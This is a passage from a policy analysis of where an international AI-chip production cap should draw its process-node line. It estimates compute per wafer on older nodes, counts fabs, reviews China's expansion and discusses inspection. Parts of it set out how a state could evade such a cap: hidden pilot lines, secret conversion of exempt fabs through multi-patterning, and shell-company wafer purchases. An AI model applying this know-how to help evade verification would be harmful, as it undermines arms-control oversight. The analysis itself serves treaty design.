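The estimate of three H100-equivalents per wafer for the TPU is still too high, for two reasons. The first is that the TPU's memory is slow. It reads data at 34 gigabytes per second, while the H100 reads at about 3,000. To produce each token (a short piece of text), a language model has to read nearly all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For a small model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, reading them takes the TPU a fifth of a second and the H100 about two thousandths. Slow memory limited the TPU's speed on four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues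 tested, all of them tiny by today's standards, with at most 100 million weights.

Google could have avoided part of this problem without changing the process. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would have tripled the speed it achieved in practice. A designer today could probably do better by attaching HBM, if the treaty left any available.

The other reason is that the TPU works only with integers. These are good enough for running a finished model, but developers train models with floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes up six times the area of an 8-bit integer multiplier, and that a floating-point adder takes up 38 times the area of an integer adder, at the same bit widths. With floating-point multipliers in the same space, the TPU's grid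 could perform at most about 15 trillion operations per second. A 28nm wafer of such chips would supply about two H100-equivalents, or fewer counting the adders' extra area.

With the line at 16nm, an exempt wafer would still provide perhaps two H100-equivalents of training capacity, compared with at least five if the line were at 7nm.

### Power and running costs

The extra electricity that older chips use is easy to estimate for a large cluster. xAI's Colossus, the biggest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice what an H100 alone draws, because servers, networking and cooling also need power.

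The next table treats each of those chips as one H100 and assumes that the overhead grows in proportion to the chips' own power. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| To match 200,000 H100s | H100 (5nm-class) | A100 (7nm) | V100 (12nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 634,000 | 1.6 million |
| Wafers | 5,300 | 17,000 | 42,000 |
| Power | 300 MW | 540 MW | 1,020 MW |
| Electricity per year | $210 million | $380 million | $710 million |

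Building the cluster from V100s would add about $500 million a year to the electricity bill. A company that sells AI services could not easily absorb that while its competitors used newer chips, but a government might, given that the original hardware cost $7 billion. Supplying a gigawatt of power to one site would probably be harder than paying for it, and a site that size is difficult to hide.

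These ratings also make the older processes look somewhat worse than they are. Nvidia sells a plug-in card version of the A100 with the same peak speed and a 250-watt limit, although it cannot hold that speed for long under heavy work. Google's fourth-generation TPU, another 7nm chip, performs 275 trillion operations per second and typically draws about 200 watts (Jouppi and Swing, 2023, *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*). That is 0.72 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly the same as the H100. The comparison slightly favors Google, since 200 watts is typical consumption and Nvidia's 700 is a maximum. Even so, a good 7nm design can use much less power than the A100's rating suggests.

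### How much of the gain comes from the process

To judge how much the line limits exempt fabs, negotiators have to separate the gain due to the process from the gain due to design, which those fabs' customers can copy. Transistor counts give a rough way to do this. If a new chip has 2.5 times as many transistors and is 2.5 times as fast, the extra transistors account for the whole gain. Any gain beyond that comes from better circuits or a higher clock speed.

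| Step | Gain in peak speed | From more transistors | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (16nm) to V100 (12nm) | 5.9× | 1.4× | 4.3× |
| V100 (12nm) to A100 (7nm) | 2.5× | 2.6× | 1.0× |
| A100 (7nm) to H100 (5nm-class) | 3.2× | 1.5× | 2.1× |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone choosing a process-node line. The two processes differ little and both chips draw 300 watts, yet the V100 is almost six times as fast. Nvidia got most of the speedup by adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one operation. The V100's die is also a third larger, which accounts for nearly all of its extra transistors.

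In the move to 7nm, by contrast, the A100's speed rose by almost exactly as much as its transistor count. Nvidia breaks the H100's improvement into 22% more processing blocks, twice as much work per block in each clock cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. These multiply to the 3.2 in the table. Nvidia credits the new process with the extra blocks and the faster clock, which together give a factor of 1.6. The doubling within each block came mainly from design, though it also used some of the new transistors. If all the extra transistors count as the process's contribution, that contribution rises to a factor of 1.9.

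An H100 redesigned for 7nm would therefore run at roughly 520 to 620 trillion operations per second, and a wafer would supply 20 to 24 H100-equivalents, compared with 12 for a wafer of A100s. By the same reasoning, a 12nm version would run at about 220 trillion operations per second, and a wafer would supply about eight H100-equivalents.

The difference in power use can also be split between process and design. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, tabulates how power, area and delay change from one process to the next. By its figures, the same circuit uses 1.4 times as much power at 7nm as at 5nm, and 2.3 times as much at 12nm. The actual chips differ by more, 1.8 times for the A100 (7nm) and 3.4 times for the V100 (12nm), because their designs are also older. With modern designs, the cluster in the previous table would need about 430 megawatts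 at 7nm and 700 megawatts at 12nm.

*Defying Moore* goes further and argues that peak speeds exaggerate what the process is worth. A chip spends part of its time calculating and part of it waiting for data from memory, and finer logic transistors do not speed up the memory. The article divides a workload into three parts, limited by calculation (c), memory bandwidth (b) and delay (l):

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (r_b ÷ s_b + r_c ÷ s_c + r_l ÷ s_l)*

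Each r is the share of running time that a part takes, and each s is how many times faster the new process makes that part. Between 12nm and 5nm, calculation becomes about nine times as fast, because 4.5 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each one switches twice as quickly. Memory bandwidth stays the same, so s_b is 1. According to the article, a language model spends 64% of its running time on calculation, 26% on memory and 10% on delay, so it runs only 2.6 times as fast overall.

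That result depends heavily on the 64% figure. Training a large model in big batches keeps the arithmetic circuits much busier. If calculation took 90% of the time and memory took 10%, the same formula would give a speed-up of 5. The formula also assumes that a 12nm chip has memory as fast as a 5nm chip's, though an agreement that tracks HBM could prevent this.

Measurements do support the general point, though. The A100's peak speed is 2.5 times the V100's, but *Defying Moore* reports that it was only 2.1 times as fast on BERT, an early language model, and 1.7 times as fast on image recognition. H100-equivalents count peak speed, so they understate what older chips can do on work of this kind.

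### Better designs for older processes

Shorter number formats are the easiest improvement to copy on an older process. The A100 doubles its speed when it drops from 16 bits to 8 and doubles it again at 4. The 12nm V100 reached only 62 trillion 8-bit operations per second because its tensor cores did not support 8-bit work. The A100 reached 624 trillion, and only about a quarter of that tenfold gain can be attributed to the process. A 12nm chip designed today would certainly have tensor cores that support 8-bit work.

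The number format also affects how inspectors should count compute. H100-equivalents are based on 16-bit operations, so they understate chips that are good only at 8-bit work. A wafer of Google's first TPUs supplies three H100-equivalents by that measure, but nearly seven if the TPU and the H100 are compared at 8 bits. American export rules account for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, and a treaty could do the same.

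A second approach replaces external memory with memory on the die. Groq, an American company, did this with its first processor, which GlobalFoundries made on a 14nm process and Groq sold commercially. The chip has no HBM and keeps a model's weights in 230 megabytes of SRAM, a fast kind of memory built from ordinary transistors. It can read them at about 80 terabytes per second, more than 25 times the H100's rate. Groq rates the chip at 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 725 square millimetres. That comes to about nine H100-equivalents per wafer, almost twice the V100's figure on a similar process.

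Groq's chips give very fast answers, but each has so little memory that running a large model takes a great deal of silicon. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM, but it would fill about 300 of Groq's chips, or the output of six or seven wafers. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 4,000 of Groq's chips.

*Defying Moore* makes the boldest claim for older processes. It describes Galileo, a 12nm design that drops much of a graphics processor's general-purpose circuitry and sends data directly to the cores that need it. Nobody has built the chip, so all the results come from simulation.

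| | Smaller Galileo | A100 | Larger Galileo | H100 (plug-in card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm-class |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 826 | 830 | 814 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 27 | 12 | 22 | 29 |

In the simulations, the smaller version trained a set of standard models 2.2 times as fast as the A100, and the larger one was 1.1 times as fast as the H100. If that were right, a 7nm line would let exempt fabs make a chip close to an H100.

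There are good reasons to discount this result. The comparison uses the H100's plug-in card, which is about a quarter slower than the standard version. The larger Galileo also lost to the H100 at training BERT, the closest thing in the test set to a modern language model, though *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which could be added to Galileo. Galileo's clock speed of 2.4 gigahertz is harder to accept, since Groq's real chip runs at 0.9 and the V100 at 1.5. Galileo performs about 2.7 times as many operations per square millimetre as Groq's chip, and almost all of that difference comes from the faster clock. Faster clocks usually need a higher voltage and therefore much more power, so a real Galileo might have to run much more slowly to stay within 350 watts.

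Still, the simulation is useful as an upper limit. A negotiator who wants a single number for each process could reasonably start from the middle column, then check whether the extremes would change the decision.

| Process | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 0.2 (K80) | 2 (TPU adapted for training) | 3 (TPU, integers only) |
| 16/14/12nm | 5 (V100) | 9 (Groq) | 27 (Galileo, simulated) |
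| 7nm | 12 (A100) | 20 (H100 redesigned for 7nm) | 24 (the same, on a more generous estimate) |

The range is widest at 16/14/12nm, especially on the high side. This matters most for a 7nm line, which would exempt those processes. The high figure is lower at 7nm than at 12nm only because nobody has published a comparable simulation for 7nm. Galileo would presumably be even faster on 7nm.

### Fixed weights and bonded memory

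Two recent designs attack the memory problem more radically, and H100-equivalents are a poor measure of both.

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights of a single model into the wiring of the chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. In early 2026 it introduced a chip made on TSMC's 6nm process that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens per second for one user on a working chip. An H100 has to read all 8 billion weights from memory for each token, so with 8-bit weights it could not exceed about 375 tokens per second for one user, though it can serve many users at once and produce far more in total. Taalas compressed most of the weights to 3 bits and acknowledged that this reduced the model's quality somewhat.

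This chip would fall under a cap set at 7nm but not one set at 5nm. The same approach could also work on the processes that a 7nm line exempts, but with smaller models. TSMC's 16nm process is about a quarter as dense as its 6nm, so the same area might hold 2 billion weights instead of 8 billion. A large model would need hundreds of dies.

The other drawback of a fixed-weight chip is that each new model needs a new chip. Google faced a milder version of this problem with its first TPU, which it made flexible enough to run the networks of 2015 and later as well as those of 2013. If an agreement froze the development of new models, however, this drawback would largely disappear, because an operator could keep using the same model for years. Fixed-weight chips would then be a cheap way to run existing models at very large scale on older processes.

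Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made the other proposal in late 2025, suggesting that 18nm memory be bonded directly onto 14nm logic, with copper contacts joining the two face to face. Data then travels a few micrometres instead of several millimetres, which saves energy and leaves room for far more connections. Wei said such a chip could reach 120 trillion operations per second at 2 trillion per watt and rival Nvidia's 4nm processors.

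This is an announcement, not a measured result. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion operations per watt and the V100 performs 0.4 trillion, so the proposed 14nm chip would have to be more efficient than the H100 and almost five times as efficient as the V100. Bonded memory could plausibly provide part of that gain, because moving data accounts for much of a chip's energy use, but the arithmetic still takes more than twice as much energy at 12nm as at 5nm. If the 120 trillion figure refers to 8-bit operations, the efficiency in 16-bit terms would be about half as high.

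Heat also limits the design. This type of memory stores data as small electric charges that leak faster as the memory warms, and in this design the memory sits directly against the hottest part of the chip. That may be why Wei's figures imply a chip of only 60 watts. Matching one H100 would take eight of these chips, each with its own links to the others.

Wei's proposal would matter to a treaty even if it fell well short of its target. Only three companies make HBM, so a treaty that tracks HBM could limit how many useful AI chips exempt fabs can supply. Bonded memory would avoid that check, because it comes from ordinary memory wafers that a cap on logic does not cover.

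HBM is a considerable constraint on conventional designs. A V100 carries four HBM stacks and an H100 carries five. Matching 200,000 H100s with V100s would take more than 6 million stacks instead of 1 million, though the V100's stacks are smaller and simpler. Inspectors who counted HBM stacks would notice such a programme before they noticed the wafers.

Connecting so many chips is also difficult, though this may not be decisive. Eight times as many chips means more switches, more cabling and about eight times as many failures, and a single failure can force a training run to restart from its last saved copy. *Defying Moore* does not address this because it simulates training within a single server. But since 2020 Google has used optical switches to link 4,096 of its 7nm TPUs into one machine. Each TPU is less than a third as fast as an H100, and the machine has a peak speed of about 1,100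 H100-equivalents.

Most of the special designs are better suited to running models than to training large ones. Training updates every weight repeatedly, so the weights can't be fixed in the wiring. The usual training methods also need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with one or two for running a model. Training a model with 70 billion weights therefore takes 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill 14 H100s or nearly 5,000 of Groq's chips.

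## Counting the fabs each line covers, and China's expansion

Calculating leakage requires both the compute per wafer and the number of wafers. Inspectors also need to know which fabs those wafers come from.

No public source counts the world's fabs by process node, but SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, comes closest. Its *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 that may start volume production in 2026 or later. Many of these make power devices, sensors or memory, so a cap would not apply to them. Processes at 28nm and finer run on 300mm wafers, and SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 fabs and lines that use these wafers, including memory plants and research lines. Non-members can buy SEMI's line-by-line forecast, which gives the node, for $5,600. A treaty body could use it as a first draft of its inspection list.

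### Sites and wafers at each line

The table gives estimates for late 2026. The site counts are based on locations chipmakers have announced and, for China, on press reports. A campus with several fab buildings counts as one site. Each row includes the sites in the rows above it, and the 28nm row is there for comparison.

| Line | Taiwan | South Korea | US | China | Elsewhere | All sites | Wafers per month |
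|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 500,000–700,000 |
| 7nm | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3–5 | 2 | 14–16 | just over 1 million |
| 16nm | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4–6 | 3 | 21–23 | 1.3–1.6 million |
| 28nm | 6 | 3 | 5 | 11–14 | 7 | 32–35 | no reliable total |

Three companies run all nine sites that a 5nm line covers. TSMC has three in Taiwan and one in Arizona, Samsung has two in South Korea, and Intel has one each in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland. TSMC is by far the largest. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who expect TSMC to end the year with 180,000 wafers a month at 3nm and nearly 100,000 at 2nm. Such figures date quickly, and in March *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a note from the research firm IDC, gave the 3nm target as 165,000. The total in the table also includes a rough allowance for TSMC's remaining 5nm lines and for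 Samsung and Intel.

A 5nm line would also affect the memory industry. Zeng reports that Samsung is starting to make the logic die at the base of its newest HBM stacks on a 4nm process, so those wafers would count toward a wafer cap.

For a 7nm line, the total wafer capacity is more certain than the number of fabs. SEMI forecast in 2025 that world capacity at 7nm and finer would pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026 and reach 1.4 million in 2028, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025). Outside China, the line adds only TSMC's 7nm fab in Taichung and an Intel plant in Israel. In China, it adds SMIC's fabs in Shanghai and Beijing, a Hua Hong fab, and possibly two fabs linked to Huawei.

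A 16nm line adds fabs that few people in the industry would now call advanced, including Samsung's in Austin, GlobalFoundries' in upstate New York, and TSMC's in Nanjing and Kumamoto. It also adds many Intel wafers but no new Intel sites, because Intel's older FinFET production lines share campuses with newer ones. Nobody publishes a world total for 16/14/12nm, so the table uses an assumed 300,000 to 500,000 wafers a month, mostly at TSMC, Samsung and Intel. This is the least reliable number in the table.

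Even a line at 16nm would exclude most contract chipmaking capacity from the cap. The research firm TrendForce expected 28nm and older processes to stay at about 70% of total capacity through 2027, with 16nm and finer making up the rest, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023).

The usual claim that inspectors would have fewer than 20 facilities to watch is therefore true for a line at 5nm or 7nm, but narrowly false at 16nm. The claim will get harder to sustain as new fabs open. The dates in the table below come from *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), an industry summary of construction projects.

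| New fab | Process | Expected production | Lines that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, second and third fabs | 3nm and 2nm | 2026 and 2027 | 5nm, 7nm, 16nm |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 3nm-class or finer | End of 2026 | 5nm, 7nm, 16nm |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2nm | 2027 | 5nm, 7nm, 16nm |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3nm | 2028 | 5nm, 7nm, 16nm |
| TSMC joint venture, Dresden, Germany | 28/22nm and 16/12nm | End of 2027 | 16nm |
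| GlobalFoundries Dresden, expansion | 28nm and 22nm FD-SOI | 2028 | None |
| Tata, Gujarat, India | 28nm and older | Delayed | None |

All three lines would cover most of the new American and Japanese capacity. Europe's new capacity is close to the 16nm boundary, and none of the lines would cover a fab in India.

### China's share of older processes

Reports on China's expansion often quote a single percentage for "mature" chips, but these percentages measure different things. The TrendForce forecast that TechPowerUp reported covers 28nm and older. *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (2026) quotes SEMI's China president on 22nm to 40nm only. Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* covers only contract manufacturing at 28nm. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) gives SEMI's figure for chips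 of every kind.

| Source | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| TechPowerUp (TrendForce forecast) | 28nm and older | 29% in 2023, 33% in 2027 |
| *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (SEMI) | 22nm to 40nm | 37% in 2026, 42% in 2028 |
| Liang | 28nm contract manufacturing | 31% in 2027 |
| City News Service (SEMI) | All chips | 20% in 2020, 32% in 2030 |

The SEMI range from 22nm to 40nm is the most useful of these for a 16nm line, because it covers the newest processes the line would exempt. China's share is also highest in this range.

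The expansion is spread over many companies. SMIC is adding 28nm capacity in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin, and invests more than $8 billion a year across all its processes. *Fab Tracker Q226* also lists additions of 30,000 wafers a month at Hua Hong in Wuxi, 40,000 at CanSemi in Guangzhou and 45,000 at Wingsky in Shanghai. Nexchip, which grew by making display drivers, finished developing a 28nm process in March 2026 and plans a fab for 55,000 wafers a month at 40nm and 28nm, according to TrendForce.

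Chinese firms account for nearly 70% of the growth in 300mm mature capacity, while TSMC plans to cut its own over the next one to three years, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). The longer an agreement takes, the more of the world's 28nm capacity will be in China.

The state funds much of this expansion. The third phase of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in capital, and city governments co-own several of SMIC's newer fabs. *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia investigation reprinted by KrASIA, reports that central and local governments also decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer receives, with Huawei getting the most.

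Demand would probably support a good part of the expansion without subsidies. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (Luke James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). In the third quarter, Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue (Ma, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, 2026).

### China's advanced output

Estimates of how much China makes at 7nm and finer differ by a factor of at least three. Nikkei's sources put current output at less than 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC alone at 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. Part of the gap may be the difference between output and capacity, since a fab with frequent stoppages ships fewer wafers than its machines could process.

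A reasonable planning range for 2026 is 20,000 to 60,000. Hua Hong may add several thousand by the end of the year, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Huawei's AI processors offer a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million of its Ascend 950 chips in 2026, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. A wafer holds 143 such dies. If SMIC gets a 70% yield on a phone chip, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, the same defect density gives a yield of about 35% on these larger dies. Each wafer then supplies about 50 working dies, enough for 25 processors, and the year's production takes around 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month.

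On those numbers, even the lowest estimate of China's capacity is enough for Huawei, which fits Epoch AI's finding that HBM is the bottleneck. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, instead describe wafers as the immediate constraint. Both could be right, because Huawei gets priority on SMIC's lines and the other designers share the capacity left after phone chips.

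No comparable 2026 estimate exists for 14nm. SMIC planned its first FinFET fab, in Shanghai, for 35,000 wafers a month. But the company can shift capacity between 14nm and 7nm because they share much of their equipment. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) reports that China's aims include stable 14nm production and a 7nm line built from Chinese equipment.

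Whether China makes 5nm-class chips depends on the definition. Nikkei's sources describe SMIC's N+3 process as comparable to 5nm, but it falls just short of the density threshold for a 5nm line, so by that measure China has no 5nm-class production. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to appear in Huawei's AI chips in late 2028. It expects N+4 to be about 20% denser than N+3, so a 5nm line would cover it.

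Until then, a 5nm line would exempt everything China makes. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so a wafer supplies roughly 12 H100-equivalents. If all of SMIC's advanced wafers went to AI chips and memory were plentiful, 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month would yield 3 to 9 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's actual output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million.

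China intends to make far more than it does now. Nikkei's sources say it aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and one source described a target of 500,000 more by 2030. The combined 600,000 would be more than two-fifths of the world capacity that SEMI expects at 7nm and finer in 2028. The larger target looks very ambitious, since SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and China's own lithography tools lag well behind. Negotiators should take the smaller target seriously and assume that China will have several times its present capacity by the time a treaty takes effect.

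### Why a count of 28nm fabs says little about AI

The number of fabs a 28nm line covers reveals little about how much AI compute they could supply. Nexchip's planned fab, for example, would add nothing to the world's AI compute if it made display drivers. If it used all 55,000 of its monthly wafers for 28nm AI chips, at the middle estimate of two H100-equivalents per wafer, it would supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Those chips alone would draw more than 4 gigawatts, so nobody would choose them while better chips were available.

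A bigger uncertainty is whether the fab will stay at 28nm. Until recently Hua Hong made only mature-node chips, and a survey in 2023 would have listed all its fabs as exempt under a 7nm line. TSMC considered several older processes for its second fab in Kumamoto before settling on 3nm. The number of fabs at a given node depends on what their owners find profitable or what their governments ask for at the time.

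China has so much older capacity that converting a small fraction of it could double the country's advanced output. SEMI forecast in 2023 that China would have capacity for 2.4 million 300mm wafers a month in 2026, including memory. The advanced output of 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month is only about 1% to 2.5% of that. The number of older fabs with suitable equipment and the time needed to convert them matter far more than the total number of older fabs.

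### What inspectors would do at a fab

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, contains the fullest list of methods. Governments would first register their production sites with a central verifier. Inspectors would then use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check that each fab has its declared capacity and makes or ships nothing without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart think this could start within a year, because it needs no new technology.

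Declared capacity is the easiest claim to test, since lithography machines set an upper limit on it:

*wafers per month = machines × exposures per hour × hours run ÷ exposures per wafer*

Suppose a fab has ten immersion machines, the most precise kind of DUV lithography machine, and each makes 250 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month. Together they make 1.5 million exposures a month. If the process needs 40 exposures per wafer, the fab can make at most 37,500 wafers a month. A manager who declares 10,000 would have to explain why the fab has more machines than it needs for that output.

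Inspectors could measure actual production by counting wafer starts, the blank wafers that enter the line each month. Fabs already give each wafer an ID and log every step it goes through, because engineers need the records to trace defects. Inspectors could check those logs against deliveries of blank wafers to the fab and shipments of finished wafers from it. Because a wafer takes about three months to finish, they would need to compare this month's shipments with the starts from three months ago, minus the wafers scrapped during production.

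Perimeter checks close the remaining gap. Scher and Thiergart describe them for data centres, where all equipment would pass through jointly monitored gates, as missiles did under the START arms treaty. The checks would work at least as well at a fab, because finished wafers leave in sealed containers through a few loading bays.

A wafer count does not show who receives the wafers. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024. At CSET's price of $9,346 each, that is more than 50,000 wafers. A wafer cap would have counted them in TSMC's total, but only a record of each batch's owners, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend, would have shown where they went.

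Any of the lines would require a manageable number of inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. Keeping 30 at every covered fab would take 270 people for a 5nm line, 420 to 480 for a 7nm line and 630 to 690 for a 16nm line. At $500,000 a year per inspector, the 16nm team would cost up to about $345 million a year, roughly 0.5% of what TSMC is investing in 2026.

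Inspection itself would be harder with the line at 16nm, mainly because more fabs would run both capped and exempt processes. TSMC, for example, makes both 16nm and 28nm chips in Nanjing. Inspectors would have to sample the supposedly exempt wafers too, since otherwise a fab could label capped wafers as 28nm.

The existing plans for a cap give little detail on any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found fab inspections in only three. The two plans with a production cap were not among them and rely on tracking the chips instead.

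### Hidden fabs

Inspections cover only the fabs that governments declare. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build an undeclared fab for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to hold for some years.

They worry that a violation will require less compute over time, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. A state that needs fewer H100-equivalents can use a smaller fab or an older process, and both are easier to conceal. Tracking chips from known fabs works just as well when the quantities are small, but it becomes harder to be sure that no unknown fab exists.

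Based on the yields per wafer, a hidden pilot line that processes 1,000 wafers a month could produce 10,000 H100-equivalents in two months with V100-type chips on 12nm, or in five months with adapted TPUs on 28nm. If a violation needed only 1,000 H100-equivalents, the line could make them in about a week on 12nm or about two weeks on 28nm.

Koopmanschap and Barten, however, expect inspectors to lose track of hidden data centres before hidden fabs, because a fab is bigger and more conspicuous than the data centre that would use its chips. They find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, while one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Their argument is convincing for existing chips but less reassuring for new ones, because a regime that cannot find small data centres depends more on knowing every fab.

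As a remedy, they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. That would work best for EUV machines, because older lithography machines have more suppliers. City News Service reports that the Chinese firm SMEE now mass-produces its own. An agreement meant to catch small violations would have to require registration of equipment sales and fabs down to 28nm, even if its cap began at 7nm.

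### How each line divides the burden

A 5nm line would cover only fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Ireland. China would have none to open to inspection, and SMIC could keep expanding on exempt processes. Beijing might well sign such an agreement, but Washington seems unlikely to, because the agreement would limit Nvidia's supply while Huawei's grew.

With a 7nm line, both sides would have fabs to inspect. China would have between a fifth and a third of the sites but only 2% to 6% of the wafers, and that gap would probably dominate the negotiations. A quota based on present output would hold China near its current share while its government is paying for a fivefold increase. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for a quota based on planned capacity, and each year of construction would strengthen their case.

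Moving the line from 7nm to 16nm adds more sites in Taiwan and the United States than in China, where the only addition is TSMC's fab in Nanjing. China would therefore object mainly to losing 14nm as an unrestricted fallback, since its firms can make those chips with less dependence on foreign equipment, and less to the extra inspections. Japan would also have a covered fab from 2026, and Germany would have one once the Dresden plant opens. At 28nm, China would become the most heavily inspected country, with more than a third of all sites.

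Taiwan has the largest share of advanced wafers whichever line is chosen, and China does not recognise it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent for working around this. Although Taiwan is not a member of the agency, it inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States.

China's declarations may be a harder problem. SMIC does not describe any of its fabs as advanced, according to an executive whom Nikkei interviewed. It has good reason not to, because American rules restrict equipment sales to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and declaring a fab to inspectors would confirm that the restrictions apply to it. China is unlikely to provide an honest list under a line at 7nm or 16nm unless the agreement bars other members from using the list to enforce export controls.

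## How an exempt fab can be converted to a capped process

Even an accurate list of fabs would go out of date, because a fab can move to a finer process while keeping most of its machines. Makers of 28nm chips print their finest layers with immersion scanners, the most precise DUV lithography machines. A fab can use the same scanners to print 14nm and 7nm chips, and with more effort chips close to 5nm, by exposing each fine layer several times.

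A converted fab's wafers count toward the cap as soon as its process crosses the threshold. The risk is that a fab is converted secretly, or that a state builds up exempt fabs and converts them after withdrawing from the agreement. The protection a line gives depends on how long conversion takes and whether inspectors would notice it.

### How multi-patterning works

A lens cannot print lines that are too close together. The limit for a single exposure is:

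*smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)*

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. An immersion scanner uses 193nm light and keeps a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Its limit is therefore about 71nm, and fabs usually stay a little above that. An EUV machine uses 13.5nm light with an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 20nm.

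| Process | Tightest metal pitch | Interleaved patterns needed with immersion |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 28nm | about 90nm | 1 |
| TSMC 16nm | 64nm | 2 |
| SMIC N+2 (7nm-class) | 40nm | 2 |
| SMIC N+3 | 32.5nm | 3 or 4 |

The simplest way past the limit is to print half of the lines at a time. To make lines 40nm apart, a fab would take these steps:

1. Split the design between two masks, each with lines 80nm apart.
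2. Coat the wafer with light-sensitive resist, expose the first mask, and etch its lines into a hard layer underneath.
3. Coat the wafer again, expose the second mask 40nm to one side, and etch its lines between the first ones.
4. Etch the combined pattern into the chip.

Alignment between the two exposures is the weak point. If the lines are 20nm wide, the gaps between them should also be 20nm. If the second exposure lands 4nm off target, the gaps will be 16nm and 24nm, and lines that are too close together can short-circuit.

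A more elaborate method avoids most of this problem. The fab prints lines 80nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pitch halves to 40nm, and the thickness of the film sets the spacing. Repeating the process halves the pitch again, which allows fabs to make fins only 30nm apart. But the walls form long loops, so the fab needs extra exposures to cut them into separate pieces, and those cuts still have to line up.

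All of this takes scanner time. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, says a 7nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. It estimates that an immersion scanner has to expose about a dozen of the most critical layers two to four times. Starting from 80 steps, that means 92 to 116 exposures per wafer, an increase of 15% to 45%.

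The extra exposures also lower the yield. Exposing twelve layers four times instead of once adds 36 exposures, each with its own chance of error. If each ruined 1% of the dies, the fab would lose about 30% of its output.

### SMIC's path from 14nm to almost 5nm

SMIC shows how far a company can get with these methods. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SMIC was offering 14nm production to customers in 2019 and selling 7nm chips by July 2022 at the latest, possibly a year earlier. It had no EUV machines. The first 7nm chips were for mining cryptocurrency and were easier to make than phone processors because they contain no dense memory. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a more complex 7nm processor, made on SMIC's N+2 process.

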